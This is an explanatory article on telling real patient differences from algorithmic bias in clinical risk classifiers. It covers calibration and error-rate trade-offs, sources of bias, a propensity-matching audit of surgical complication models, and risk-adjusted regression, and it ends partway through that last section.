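# Real patient differences or algorithmic bias: interpreting a clinical classifier's predictions across demographic groups

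## What a difference in predicted risk between groups can mean

Clinical prediction models estimate how likely a patient is to have a disease or suffer an event such as a heart attack or death in hospital. Developers fit them to the records of past patients. A model takes covariates, which are recorded facts such as age, blood pressure or earlier diagnoses, and returns a predicted risk, the estimated probability of the outcome for that patient. Doctors often set a risk threshold and offer a test, a drug or closer monitoring to everyone above it.

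Researchers who compare a model's results for women and men, or for Black and White patients, often find that it predicts higher average risk for one group or misses more of one group's sick patients. Sex and race are sensitive characteristics, meaning traits on which unequal treatment is suspect, so such a gap raises the suspicion of bias. But it may also reflect a real covariate difference, which is a difference in medically relevant facts that changes the groups' true risk. Any part of the gap that comes from the model, its data or the outcome its developers chose to predict is algorithmic bias. A gap can have both causes.

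Researchers seldom ask what a difference in predicted risk between groups means. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 highly cited papers on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19 and found none that reported a fairness metric, which measures how far a model's results differ between groups. Even when a paper does report one, it is easy to misread.

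### An example with no bias in it

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, 40% of the men and 20% of the women have a certain condition. The risk of a bad outcome depends only on this condition, and is 30% for men and women who have it and 5% for those who don't. A model predicts every patient's risk correctly, and the hospital flags everyone who has the condition.

| | Men | Women |
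|---|---|---|
| With the condition, so flagged | 400 | 200 |
| Flagged, outcome occurs | 120 | 60 |
| Flagged, no outcome | 280 | 140 |
| Not flagged, outcome occurs | 30 | 40 |
| Not flagged, no outcome | 570 | 760 |
| Mean predicted risk | 15% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 30 of 150 = 20% | 40 of 100 = 40% |
| False positive rate | 280 of 850 = 33% | 140 of 900 = 16% |
| Outcome rate among flagged patients | 30% | 30% |

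The false negative rate is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model misses. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome whom it flags. Every predicted risk is correct, and a man and a woman with the same condition get the same treatment. The model is also calibrated within groups. In each group, 5% of patients with a predicted risk of 5% have the outcome, and the same holds for 20% and 30%. But someone who saw only the false negative and false positive rates could complain that the model overlooks women twice as often as men, or that it gives men twice as many false alarms.

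The error rates differ because fewer women have the condition, so a larger share of the women who go on to have the outcome come from the big low-risk majority, where no model with this information could identify them. Economists call this infra-marginality. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) explain that error rates average over patients far from the threshold, while equal treatment depends on how patients close to it are handled. In their view, a gap in error rates reflects the shape of each group's risk distribution more than the quality of the decisions.

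The same pattern appears in real data. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) modelled diabetes risk from age, body mass index and race or ethnicity in about 18,000 participants of a US national health survey. It applied one screening threshold to everyone, 1.5%, which is roughly the risk at which a test starts to do more good than harm. The false negative rate was still 1.7% for White patients and under 0.1% for Asian patients. Bringing both rates to 0.7% would mean screening White patients above 0.9% and Asian patients only above 2.5%. Some White patients would then get a test expected to do them more harm than good, and some Asian patients would miss a test expected to help them.

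Moshawih, Gharaibeh and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Pharmacotherapy-Driven Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Using Interpretable Machine Learning*, found that a heart-risk model from Jordan had false negative rates of 24% in women and 10% in men, and false positive rates of 20% in women and 51% in men. They concluded that the model tends to over-flag men. But calibration was acceptable in both sexes, and a higher rate of heart disease among men would push the error rates apart in this direction even if every man's predicted risk were correct. A difference in disease rates may not fully explain the gap, since the model also ranked men less accurately. The chance that it ranked a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it was 0.76 for men and 0.85 for women. The error rates alone can't separate these explanations.

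*Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)* (Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues, 2024) sets out 31 items from an expert panel for people who build and use clinical prediction models. According to a 2025 review, *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, the panel advises against looking for bias with measures that vary with how common a disease is, such as error rates. Error rates remain useful where nobody expects the task itself to be harder for one group. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues give the example of speech recognition, where systems made twice as many errors on Black speakers as on White speakers.

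### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

When the outcome is more common in one group, a model generally cannot be calibrated within each group and also make errors at equal rates in both. The proofs of this grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk far more often than White ones. Its developer answered that a high-risk label meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

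Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right, because one equation ties the quantities together:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is how common the outcome is in the group, and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome. For the men in the invented example, the formula gives 0.15/0.85 × 0.7/0.3 × 0.8 = 0.33, and for the women 0.10/0.90 × 0.7/0.3 × 0.6 = 0.16. If two groups have the same FNR and the same PPV, and that PPV is below 100%, then their FPRs must differ whenever p differs.

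To lower the women's false negative rate in the example from 40% to 20%, the hospital must find 20 more women who will have the outcome, all of them among the 800 without the condition. Because these women have a 5% risk, it must flag 400 of them to find 20. The women's false positive rate rises to 58%, and those 400 women are flagged while 600 men at the same risk are not. *Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) instead holds the error rates fixed and shows that the meaning of a result then differs between groups. If a test correctly classifies 80% of patients with the outcome and 80% of those without it, a patient who tests positive has a 50% chance of the outcome in a group where 20% have it, but a 63% chance in a group where 30% do.

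The conflict does not depend on a threshold. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the outcome is equally common in both groups: calibration within groups, the same average predicted risk in both groups for people who have the outcome, and the same for people who don't. Calibration makes the predicted risks in a group add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome. If p is the proportion of the group with the outcome, a is their average predicted risk and b is the average for those without it, then p = p × a + (1 − p) × b, which rearranges to b/(1 − a) = p/(1 − p). Two groups with the same a and b must therefore have the same p, unless prediction is perfect (a = 1 and b = 0). In the example, a is 25% for men and 20% for women, and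 b is 13% and 9%.

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) points out that the theorems apply to a single output, so a calibrated score can sometimes be used with a yes-or-no rule that has equal error rates. The invented hospital could do this with a threshold of 10%. It would give a score of 30% to 327 randomly chosen men out of the 400 with the condition, and 7.7% to all other men. It would give 21% to the 200 women with the condition and 108 randomly chosen women without it, and 5% to all other women. The scores would then be calibrated, and both sexes would have a false negative rate of 35% and a false positive rate of 27%. However, the hospital would fail to flag 73 men whose real risk is 30%, and would give 108 women whose real risk is 5% places they don't need.

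Calibration is the more useful of the two properties for a patient who wants to know what a predicted risk means, but it is a weak guarantee. A model that gives every man 15% and every woman 10% is calibrated within each group if those are the groups' actual rates. With a threshold of 12%, it would flag all the men and none of the women. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare such a model to a bank that judges loan applicants only by their neighbourhood. The bank's scores can be calibrated even though it denies loans to creditworthy people whose individual records it chose to ignore.

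### Where a gap can come from

Unequal errors can arise without bias, but bias also causes them. Changing one part of the invented example at a time shows how the possible sources differ.

- Covariate shift is the case in the table. The groups differ in their covariates, but the same covariates mean the same risk in every group, so a model that knows the condition gains nothing from knowing the sex. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, who draw each kind of shift as a causal graph, show that even the best possible model will then generally perform differently across groups.

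- Under outcome shift, the same recorded covariates mean a different risk in different groups, usually because some unrecorded factor varies between them. Suppose the condition carries a 40% risk for women and 30% for men. A model without sex learns the average over all 600 patients who have the condition, 33%, which is too high for the men and too low for the women. The difference in risk is real, and the model's failure to follow it is bias. When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues left race and ethnicity out of their diabetes model, a predicted risk of 1% corresponded to a true rate of about 1.6% in Asian patients and 0.5% in White patients.

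- The outcome label may be wrong. Developers often predict a stand-in outcome, a recorded quantity in place of the one that matters. Suppose doctors record the outcome in every man who has it but in only two of every three women. Women with the condition then seem to have a risk of 20%, the model learns 20%, and a check against the same records finds perfect calibration. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues saw this effect when they trained a model on doctors' diagnoses of diabetes alone, without the survey's blood tests. It understated the risk of every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though race and ethnicity were among its inputs. Paulus and Kent stress that detecting such an error takes outside knowledge of how the records came about.

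- Covariates may be badly measured in one group. If the records miss the condition in half of the women who have it, the hospital flags 100 women instead of 200, and the women's false negative rate rises from 40% to 70%. Of the flagged women 30% still have the outcome, so a check on flagged patients alone turns up nothing. The fault appears among the unflagged women, whose true risk is 7.8% where the model puts it at 5%.

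- Selection into the data can distort risk. Suppose all the women who have the outcome reach the hospital's records, but half of those who stay well never appear there. In those records 60 of 130 women with the condition have the outcome, which is 46% instead of 30%. Pfohl and colleagues show that a model fitted to each group survives selection that depends only on covariates or group, but loses its calibration when selection depends on the outcome. Moshawih and colleagues built their final model on equal numbers of patients with and without heart disease, whereas only about 5% of their patients with complete laboratory results had developed it. Its good calibration therefore holds for a sample in which half the patients fall ill.

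- There may be too little data on one group. This does small harm if the majority's pattern also holds for the minority, and a good deal if it doesn't. Paulus and Kent cite the Framingham Heart Study, which drew its participants from one racially homogeneous town in Massachusetts and whose risk scores can lead doctors to overtreat or undertreat some ethnic minorities. In the review by Rountree and colleagues, 13 of the 14 cardiovascular papers with data on race or ethnicity drew more than half of their patients from a single group.

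- The model may use the sensitive characteristic through surrogates, variables that reveal it. A record of gynaecological surgery, for instance, reveals that a patient is female.

Surrogates complicate all the other cases, because leaving sex or race out of a model does not remove it from the data. Paulus and Kent warn that flexible machine-learning methods can predict race from other variables whether or not developers include it. This indirect use of sex or race can help or harm patients, depending on the other source of the difference. Under outcome shift, a history of gynaecological surgery helps a model without sex raise its predictions for some women with the condition towards the correct 40%. If doctors under-record women's outcomes, the same history helps the model lower its predictions for these women towards a false 20%.

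Developers also cannot simply remove every variable that carries group information, because nearly every covariate in common use correlates at least partly with group membership, as Corbett-Davies and Goel note. In the invented example, two in three patients with the condition are men. Without the condition as an input, the model would have to give everyone a predicted risk of 12.5%, which is too low for men on average, too high for women, and no help in finding the patients at risk. The condition causes the outcome but also correlates with sex, so a test that checks only whether predictions correlate with sex will flag a model that is working properly, and checks on a real model have to go further.

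### Real differences and just ones

A real difference is a difference in patients' true risk, whatever its cause. The men in the invented example may have the condition more often because they work in dustier places, but their 15% is still correct, and lowering it would not protect their lungs. Pfohl and colleagues trace many differences between racial and ethnic groups in health data to unequal exposure to the social and structural determinants of health, such as living conditions and access to care. Biology is often the wrong explanation. Rountree and colleagues point out that race is a social category that contains no biological information, and that even recorded sex tends to reflect effects of gender as well.

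People disagree about what this implies for the model. Corbett-Davies and Goel, writing about reoffending, accept that past discrimination helped to produce the differences between groups, but think it misleading to call an algorithm unfair for measuring present risk accurately. Their argument is persuasive when a patient is deciding whether to take a statin, because the patient wants an accurate estimate. Paulus and Kent limit concerns about fairness to what they call polar decisions, where a prediction at one end of the scale is plainly better for the patient, as when a hospital rations organs or intensive-care beds by predicted risk. In these cases, people may have reason to contest the allocation even if the model is accurate.

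Accuracy is a weaker defense of a difference in predicted risk when unjust care affects the outcome being predicted. Paulus and Kent describe models that predict death in intensive care and so inform decisions about when further treatment is futile. If some hospitals treat less aggressively or give worse care, more of their patients die, and a model trained on those deaths will correctly predict more deaths among similar patients. Doctors who rely on it may withdraw treatment earlier from people who already get less of it, and the next round of data will match the model's predictions. Paulus and Kent consider the recorded deaths a wrong label because they are an imperfect proxy for deaths under ideal care. Whether the difference counts as real or as bias depends on whether the model is supposed to predict deaths under actual care or under ideal care.

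## Complications after surgery: a sequence of checks on one hospital's models

In a real hospital nobody knows each patient's true risk, so researchers who want to explain a gap between groups have to change things such as the model's inputs, its training data or the patients they test it on, and see whether the gap changes. Tripathi, Fritz and colleagues (2020), in *(Un)fairness in Post-operative Complication Prediction Models*, ran a sequence of such checks on models that predict complications after surgery. One of their main concerns was surrogates, inputs that indirectly reveal a patient's sex, because a model that uses them can look very much like one that responds to real covariate differences.

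Their data covered 52,499 operations on adults at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis between 2012 and 2016. The models used only what staff knew before the operation: medical history, body measurements, recent blood tests, vital signs, smoking and drinking, the type of surgery, and the anaesthetist's grade of the patient's overall health. They predicted death within 30 days and acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The researchers identified kidney injury by a rise of at least 0.3 mg/dL or 50% within 48 hours in blood creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear.

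| Group | Patients | Died within 30 days | Acute kidney injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26,206 | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| Men | 25,897 | 4.2% | 7.8% |
| Black | 10,207 | 2.7% | 6.5% |
| White | 39,838 | 3.4% | 6.1% |
| Other or missing race | 2,454 | 8.5% | 8.2% |

Each outcome was about 1.6 times as common in men as in women. The gaps between Black and White patients were smaller and went in opposite directions for the two outcomes. The last row is hard to interpret because a missing entry can mean that a patient declined to answer or arrived too ill to be asked. The researchers compared only Black and White patients.

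They trained five kinds of classifier: logistic regression, which adds up weighted covariates; a decision tree; a random forest, which averages many trees; gradient boosting, which builds small trees one after another to correct earlier errors; and a deep neural network. In training, a missed death counted 25 times as much as a false alarm, and a missed kidney injury 14 times as much. With those weights, a model should flag anyone whose risk of death is above 1 in 26 (3.8%) or whose risk of kidney injury is above 1 in 15 (6.7%). Both thresholds are above the average rate for women and below the average rate for men, so a model given only patients' sex would flag every man and no woman. How far the trained models depart from that pattern depends on what the other covariates add.

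The checks address why the models predict higher average risk for one group and, separately, why they make more errors in one group. A difference in how often the models flag each group did not count as a fault in itself. Women, for example, might have lower risk because fewer of them smoke.

### Changing or deleting the recorded sex and race

The easiest check is to reverse the recorded sex of every test patient, leave everything else unchanged and rerun the trained model. If the model had been using the sex field to give men higher risks, the gap in average predictions would shrink or change direction. In St Louis the gap persisted, and in some cases it grew. Where it grew, the model had on average been using the field to give women slightly higher risks than men with the same covariates. Retraining the models without the sex field also left the gap in place. The smaller race gaps also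 stayed about the same when Tripathi and colleagues swapped race or left it out.

These results make it unlikely that the models' gaps came from the sex or race field itself. They can't be used to separate real covariate differences from surrogates, because both remain when a field is removed. Ideal body weight, which clinicians calculate from height and sex, was an unusually clean surrogate for sex in the surgical records. A common version of the formula gives a man 4.5 kg more than a woman of the same height, so any model with both height and ideal body weight can recover every patient's sex. The researchers dropped ideal body weight from a later step of their analysis. If the classifiers kept it, training them without the sex field removed no information about sex.

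Swapping the recorded sex also has a weakness. The record of a woman about to have her ovaries removed becomes that of a man about to have the same operation. The training data contain no such patient, so the model's output for this record is poor evidence of how it treats real men.

### Matching women with similar men

A more informative check compares only patients who resemble each other. For this the researchers borrowed a method that medical statisticians use when they want to estimate the effect of a treatment without a randomised trial. Austin (2011), in *An Introduction to Propensity Score Methods for Reducing the Effects of Confounding*, defines the propensity score as the probability that a person receives the treatment, given that person's recorded covariates. In the surgical study, group membership takes the place of treatment:

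e = P(Z = 1 | X)

Here Z is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man (or 1 for a Black patient and 0 for a White one), and X stands for the other recorded covariates. A logistic regression estimates the score. Among people with the same score, the covariates have the same distribution in both groups, so the researchers can match on the score instead of on dozens of separate covariates. They pair each woman with a man whose score is within a set distance of hers, if there is one. This distance, called the caliper, was 0.05 in this study. They then drop anyone without a partner and compare the model's results for the women and men who remain.

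In the invented hospital, the condition is the only covariate. Of the 600 patients who have it, 200 are women, so these patients have a score of 0.33. Patients without it have a score of 0.57. Matching pairs the 200 women who have the condition with 200 of the men who have it, and pairs 600 of the 800 women who don't with the 600 men who don't. The other 200 women have no match. The average predicted risk was higher for men in the full population, but it is 11% for both sexes in the matched one.

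Matching greatly reduced the sex gap in the St Louis models' average predictions, and the pattern was similar across classifiers. Most of that gap therefore came from recorded differences between the women and the men, such as their operations and existing illnesses. Matching also eliminated or reversed the race gap in average predictions.

Tripathi and colleagues took the race result to mean that unobserved factors explain part of the difference. This seems doubtful, because a prediction depends only on the model's inputs, so two groups with identical inputs will get identical average predictions however else they differ. The race field could in principle carry the influence of something unobserved, but swapping it had changed little. A gap that reverses after matching more probably reflects imperfect matches, or a covariate that the classifiers use but the propensity score omits.

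The more reassuring result for sex also has a problem. If a model used height only as a proxy for sex, matching women with men of the same height would remove that part of the gap too, and the researchers would count it as explained by covariates. Matching shows that recorded variables account for a gap, but someone still has to decide which of those variables are medically relevant and which only stand in for demographic group.

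### Surrogates and patients without a partner

The propensity model helps with that decision because it is a regression that predicts sex, so the covariates with large weights are the ones that reveal it. The researchers chose a relatively transparent method for this reason. Gynaecological and prostate surgery stood out because only one sex has each operation, and breast surgery because almost all of its patients are women. Ideal body weight stood out because its formula differs by sex, and height because men are taller on average.

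They used judgement to decide which of these variables to keep. They took ideal body weight out of the propensity score because it adds no information beyond sex and height. They kept height, although it strongly separated the sexes, because it might matter for other calculations. Another team could reasonably have chosen differently and got a different matched sample. Leaving out the type of surgery, for instance, would allow many more women to be matched, but it might pair a woman having a hysterectomy with a man having a hernia repaired.

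With these choices, 2.8% of the Black patients in the test data had no White match. In the comparison by sex, 69% of one group, women according to the paper's coding, had no match of the other sex. The researchers attribute this to differences in operations and risk factors. Women having gynaecological surgery contribute essentially nothing to the matched comparison, because no man has the same operation. Their propensity score is close to 1, but Austin explains that the method assumes everyone has some chance of belonging to either group.

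The sizes of the groups probably contributed as well. The hospital had almost four White patients for every Black patient, so Black patients had many possible matches, but it had only about one man for every woman. If each man can be matched only once, some women go unmatched whenever the two groups differ at all. In the invented hospital, 200 women went unmatched because there were too few men without the condition, and all of them would have been matched if there had been four times as many men. The share of unmatched patients is therefore an imperfect measure of overlap, the extent to which each group contains patients comparable with those of the other.

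A wider caliper keeps more patients but accepts poorer matches. Austin recommends a caliper of 0.2 standard deviations of the score's log-odds and reports that a caliper of this kind can remove about 99% of the bias from measured covariates. Researchers can also weight patients instead of discarding them, but weighting can't make up for an absence of comparable men.

The matching result for the sex gap therefore applies only to the 31% of women who were matched to a man. These women had operations that men also have, and they are probably taller than the hospital's average woman. The result doesn't show how the models treat a woman about to have a hysterectomy, because no man is comparable to her. For her, it is more useful to check whether the predicted risk is correct.

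### Why the error rates differ

The classifiers' errors also differed between groups. All five missed a markedly larger share of kidney injury cases in women than in men, and gave women fewer false alarms. About the same share of flagged women and flagged men did not develop it. The invented hospital's unbiased model gives the same pattern, and Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that these rates depend on how common the outcome is. For deaths, the classifiers missed about the same share of cases in women as in men and again gave women fewer false alarms.

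Errors in predicting kidney injury did not differ meaningfully by race. In the death models, flagged Black patients survived more often than flagged White patients, and the random forest and gradient boosting models produced modestly more false alarms for Black patients overall. These extra false alarms may be more worrying than they look, because Black patients died less often than White patients and a lower death rate normally goes with fewer false alarms. They suggest that the two models overestimate the risk for some Black patients.

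Swapping the recorded sex did not change the gaps in error rates between the sexes. Training without sex and race made the gaps in false negative rates slightly smaller and the gaps in false positive rates slightly larger.

The researchers next considered group size as a possible source of bias. The figures in the table imply about 275 deaths among Black patients and about 1,350 among White patients. A model might have too few deaths among Black patients to learn from, or it might learn patterns from White patients that don't fit Black patients. The researchers expected the first problem to do the most harm in flexible classifiers such as the random forest, and the second in logistic regression, which gives each covariate a single weight for everyone.

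The researchers first reduced the number of White patients in the training data to match the number of Black patients. The gaps did not close, and several widened. The false negative rate fell for Black patients but rose for White patients, which the researchers did not consider a good solution. Logistic regression, which they expected to handle the smaller dataset best, varied the most. This check can show whether the larger number of White patients was skewing the models, but it can't make up for a shortage of data on Black patients, because it adds none.

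Other work has found similar results. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022), a theoretical analysis, finds that discarding training data from the larger group generally helps the smaller one, except when both groups follow the same pattern, because the discarded data would then have been useful for both. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024) varied each group's share of the training data. Raising a group's share sometimes did little to improve its predictions, and for gender and ethnicity, one group got better predictions whatever the proportions, so representation could not be the only cause of the difference.

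Training a separate model for each group tests more directly for borrowed patterns, because a model trained only on Black patients can't have learned anything from White ones. In St Louis this narrowed the gaps somewhat, so some of the difference in errors probably arose because one pattern did not fit both groups equally well. The random forest and logistic regression showed no consistent difference, and a good part of the gaps remained.

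### What matching did to the errors

Matching changed the gaps in error rates substantially, especially between the sexes, but in no consistent direction, and it sometimes reversed them. Tripathi and colleagues conclude that differences in covariates explain only part of the disparity in errors. The invented hospital shows how this can be true even though the sex gap in average predictions shrank greatly. In the first two columns, the condition carries a 30% risk for both sexes. In the last two, it carries a 40% risk for women, and a model that doesn't use sex predicts 33% for everyone with the condition.

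| | Same risk: men | Same risk: women | Higher risk for women: men | Higher risk for women: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean predicted risk, all patients | 15% | 10% | 16% | 11% |
| Mean predicted risk, matched patients | 11% | 11% | 12% | 12% |
| False negative rate, all patients | 20% | 40% | 20% | 33% |
| False negative rate, matched patients | 33% | 33% | 33% | 27% |

Matching gives both sexes the same inputs, so a model that makes little use of sex must give them the same average prediction. It does so even in the last two columns, where its predictions are wrong for both sexes. Error rates also depend on which patients actually fall ill, so if something outside the records raises women's risk, a gap in errors remains after matching. In this example, the model misses a larger share of the women who fall ill before matching, but a larger share of the men afterward, because a larger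 share of the matched women who fall ill have the condition and so get flagged.

A gap in errors that remains after matching therefore suggests that something is missing from the covariates, though some of the reversals may be due to chance because the matched data include so few deaths. The researchers suggest several possible causes. Men's operations may vary more than the recorded type of surgery shows. The records contain very little about patients' social and economic circumstances. And American epidemiologists long struggled to include people other than White men in their studies, so the risk factors that doctors routinely record may be the ones that matter most for White men.

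The outcome label is another possible explanation, and none of the checks tests it because they all take the recorded outcomes as correct. Women tend to have less muscle than men and therefore lower creatinine. A man whose creatinine rises by 40%, from 1.0 to 1.4 mg/dL, meets the definition of kidney injury because the rise exceeds 0.3 mg/dL, but a woman with the same percentage rise, from 0.7 to 0.98 mg/dL, does not. Some of the difference between 4.8% and 7.8% could come from the definition, and a model trained on these labels would reproduce that difference.

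### Patients with the same health grade

As a check on the statistics, the researchers asked clinicians which covariate should matter most. The clinicians agreed on the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) physical status grade, which was also one of the most important inputs in the models. An anaesthetist assigns the grade before surgery, from I for a healthy patient to V for one who will die without the operation, and marks emergencies separately. (Grade VI is for brain-dead organ donors.) Comparing the models' error rates on patients with the same grade is easier to explain to doctors than propensity score matching, and it doesn't exclude patients who lack a match.

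The researchers merged grades II and III into one group and grades IV and V into another. Healthy patients almost never died or had kidney injury, so error rates for them were uninformative. In grades II and III, every classifier missed a larger share of deaths among Black patients than among White patients, a gap that was absent in the population as a whole. In grades IV and V, where deaths were common enough for the classifiers to learn from, they missed few deaths, but some differences between the races remained.

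The finding for grades II and III is important if it holds, because doctors may not already be watching these patients closely. But the merged grade is very broad. Grades II and III together made up 78% of 56,820 operations at another American hospital in *Reliability of the ASA Physical Status Classification System in Predicting Surgical Morbidity* (Li, Walco and colleagues, 2021). Black and White patients within the merged grade may still differ in how ill they are, and that alone could make the error rates for the two groups differ.

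The grade is also partly subjective. In *Mind the gap*, a study that compared ratings by different professions, anaesthetists agreed with an expert board on 63% of patients and surgeons on 52%. Li and colleagues found that men had 1.24 times the odds of women of getting a higher grade after adjustment for recorded illnesses, age and weight. Anaesthetists may be noticing real illness that the records omit, or they may be overrating men's illness. If they are overrating it, men are less ill than women with the same grade, and comparing the two is biased.

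### Who gains from the model

The checks so far compare groups that the researchers chose in advance. That can miss a group nobody thought of, such as patients of one surgical specialty. The last step in the St Louis study therefore asked which patients the full model helps, compared with a basic model that has only the type of surgery, age, race and sex. The basic model represents what an experienced clinician already takes into account. Each prediction earned a score:

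U = w₁ × y × p + w₂ × (1 − y) × (1 − p)

Here p is the predicted risk and y is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 otherwise. For deaths, w₁ was 25 and w₂ was 1. If a patient died and the full model had predicted a 30% risk while the basic model had predicted 10%, the full model gained 25 × 0.2 = 5 points. If the patient survived, the full model lost 0.2 points. A decision tree then sorted patients by their covariates into groups with larger and smaller gains. A doctor can follow the tree's branches for one patient and decide how much to trust the prediction.

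For deaths, the full model improved predictions more for patients aged between 50 and 72 than for others. It helped less in several specialties, and for some thoracic surgery patients it did worse than the basic model. The tree did not split on sex. For kidney injury, the tree split strongly on race and only weakly on sex, the opposite of what the error rates had suggested. Both results can hold because the basic model already includes each patient's sex and race, so the tree measures what the rest of the medical record adds. For kidney injury, the record seems to add different amounts for Black and White patients.

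The scoring rule distorts this comparison somewhat. Because it gives deaths a weight of 25, raising the prediction for any patient whose true risk is above 1 in 26 improves the expected score, all the way up to a prediction of 100%. For a patient with a true risk of 10%, a prediction of 100% has an expected score of 2.5, while the correct prediction scores about 1.1. Some of the groups that appear to gain may just be high-risk groups for which the full model predicts higher risks. Squared error would be a better basis for such a guide because it rewards accurate probabilities.

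### Later uses of the procedure

The same group applied some of these checks to models that predict delirium, a sudden disturbance of attention and awareness that is common after major surgery. They trained random forests on 12,699 patients at Barnes-Jewish and on 48,435 in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records (Tripathi, Fritz and colleagues, 2022, *Algorithmic bias in machine learning based delirium prediction*). Leaving out age, sex and race again changed little in the Barnes-Jewish model.

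Matching reversed a gap in the model's sensitivity between Black and White patients. Sensitivity is the share of delirium cases the model detected, or one minus the false negative rate. In the St Louis test data, it was 2 percentage points above average for Black patients and 4 points below average for White patients. Among matched patients, it was 5 points below average for Black patients and 5 points above average for White patients. Delirium was more common among Black patients in the test data (54%, compared with 44% of White patients), which may have hidden the model's weakness in missing a larger share of their cases than of similar White patients' cases.

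In Tripathi and colleagues' summary of how well the models rank patients, matching reduced the difference between groups in three of twelve comparisons, all between age groups, increased it in three and left it unchanged to two decimal places in six. This doesn't support their statement that matching reduced the discrepancies in most cases. They also warn that matching may exclude patients with large gaps in their records, for whom the model works worse, so the difference between groups can shrink merely because those patients were excluded.

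In *Preoperative prediction model for risk of readmission after total joint replacement surgery*, Digumarthi, Amin and colleagues (2024) used matching to test their model for bias at Novant Health, a hospital group in the southeastern United States. The model predicts which joint replacement patients will return to hospital within 30 days or need a nursing or rehabilitation facility. After matching, women's risk was still about 1.5 percentage points higher than other patients'. The gap was 3.3 points for patients on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65, and 3.1 points for those on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. The team treated these gaps as bias and set a separate threshold for each group to bring their error rates closer together.

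This goes further than the evidence allows. Patients on Medicaid may have less help at home than their records show, in which case some of the 3.1 points is real risk that the adjustment hides. One-to-one matching also left out many patients. About 60% of the patients had Medicare and the team used each patient only once, so at least a third of the Medicare patients could not have been matched.

Some researchers draw the opposite conclusion when people have no match. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Whence Is A Model Fair?*, matched people in several standard datasets, most of them from outside medicine. In a census dataset used to predict income, only 19% of the test data could be matched by sex, and the gap in predictions within that part fell from 19 points to zero. Their algorithm appears to match people on the predicted outcome instead of on the chance of belonging to a group, which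 would close that gap automatically. In a survey of health care use, the racial gap in predictions disappeared after matching, but the racial gap in the share of heavy users the model identified grew by half.

Peng and colleagues treat people without a match as likely victims of discrimination and change the thresholds for them. In surgery, this method would adjust the predictions for women having gynaecological operations because no men have those operations. These women lack a match because of their anatomy, so the missing match is not evidence that the model misestimates their risk.

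Checks like these are not routine. In *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*, Ahmed (2026) finds that surgery still has no standard way to audit its prediction models for bias. Ahmed cites a 2026 model of wound infection after abdominal surgery that ranked patients very accurately but whose developers did not report how it performed in any racial or ethnic group.

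## Choosing what to control for: risk-adjusted regression

The researchers in St Louis had to use judgement to decide which covariates to match patients on, and a different choice could have changed the answer. Auditors make the same decision whenever they compare similar patients across groups. Controlling for a covariate means comparing only patients who share its value, either by matching them or by putting the covariate in a regression next to group membership. If an auditor leaves out a medically relevant covariate, a real difference between groups looks like bias. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Controlling for a surrogate for group membership hides bias, an error called included-variable bias. For example, if a model uses height only to tell the sexes apart, matching women with men of the same height conceals this.

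Suppose that groups A and B have 1,000 patients each and that every patient has a 10% risk. A billing code unrelated to risk appears in the records of 80% of group A and 20% of group B, perhaps because one clinic uses it and mostly treats group A. A faulty model flags 50% of the patients with the code and 10% of those without it, so it flags 420 patients in group A (42%) and 180 in group B (18%). If the auditor controls for the code, the gap falls to zero, because the model flags patients with the same code status at the same rate in both groups. The adjustment hides the fault, since the code is the only reason for the gap and using it has no medical justification.

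The table compares this case with the invented hospital, which correctly flags everyone who has the condition.

| | Invented hospital: men and women | Billing code: groups A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 40% and 20% | 42% and 18% |
| Gap with no controls | 20 points | 24 points |
| Gap after controlling for every covariate | 0 | 0 |
| Gap between patients at equal risk | 0 | 24 points |

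Only the last row distinguishes the unbiased hospital from the biased model. Propensity score matching gives the same result as controlling for every covariate, because it pairs patients who have the code with each other.

In such a clean example the auditor could leave the code out, but real covariates are harder to sort. *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, by Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, illustrates the problem with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement held back Black employees and had little to do with job performance. In a simplified version, half the employees are Black and half have a diploma. The chance of promotion rises with experience for those with a diploma and is zero for everyone else. The racial gap is zero if the analyst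 controls for both experience and diploma, but if the analyst controls for experience alone, it is half the correlation between race and having a diploma. If 80% of White and 20% of Black employees have diplomas, that correlation is −0.6, and Black employees are 30 percentage points less likely to be promoted.

The regression with both variables describes the company's decisions perfectly but misses the harm. However, a diploma probably predicts job performance a little, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge, and the same is true of almost any covariate. Sorting controls into permitted and forbidden ones ignores how strongly each one predicts the outcome.

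### Controlling for risk alone

Their solution, risk-adjusted regression, replaces the list of controls with one number per person, the estimated risk. It has three steps.

1. The auditor estimates each person's risk from all the available data, including group membership. A covariate then counts only as far as it predicts the outcome, so the billing code counts for nothing and a serious illness counts for a lot. Including the group lets the estimate capture any outcome shift between groups.

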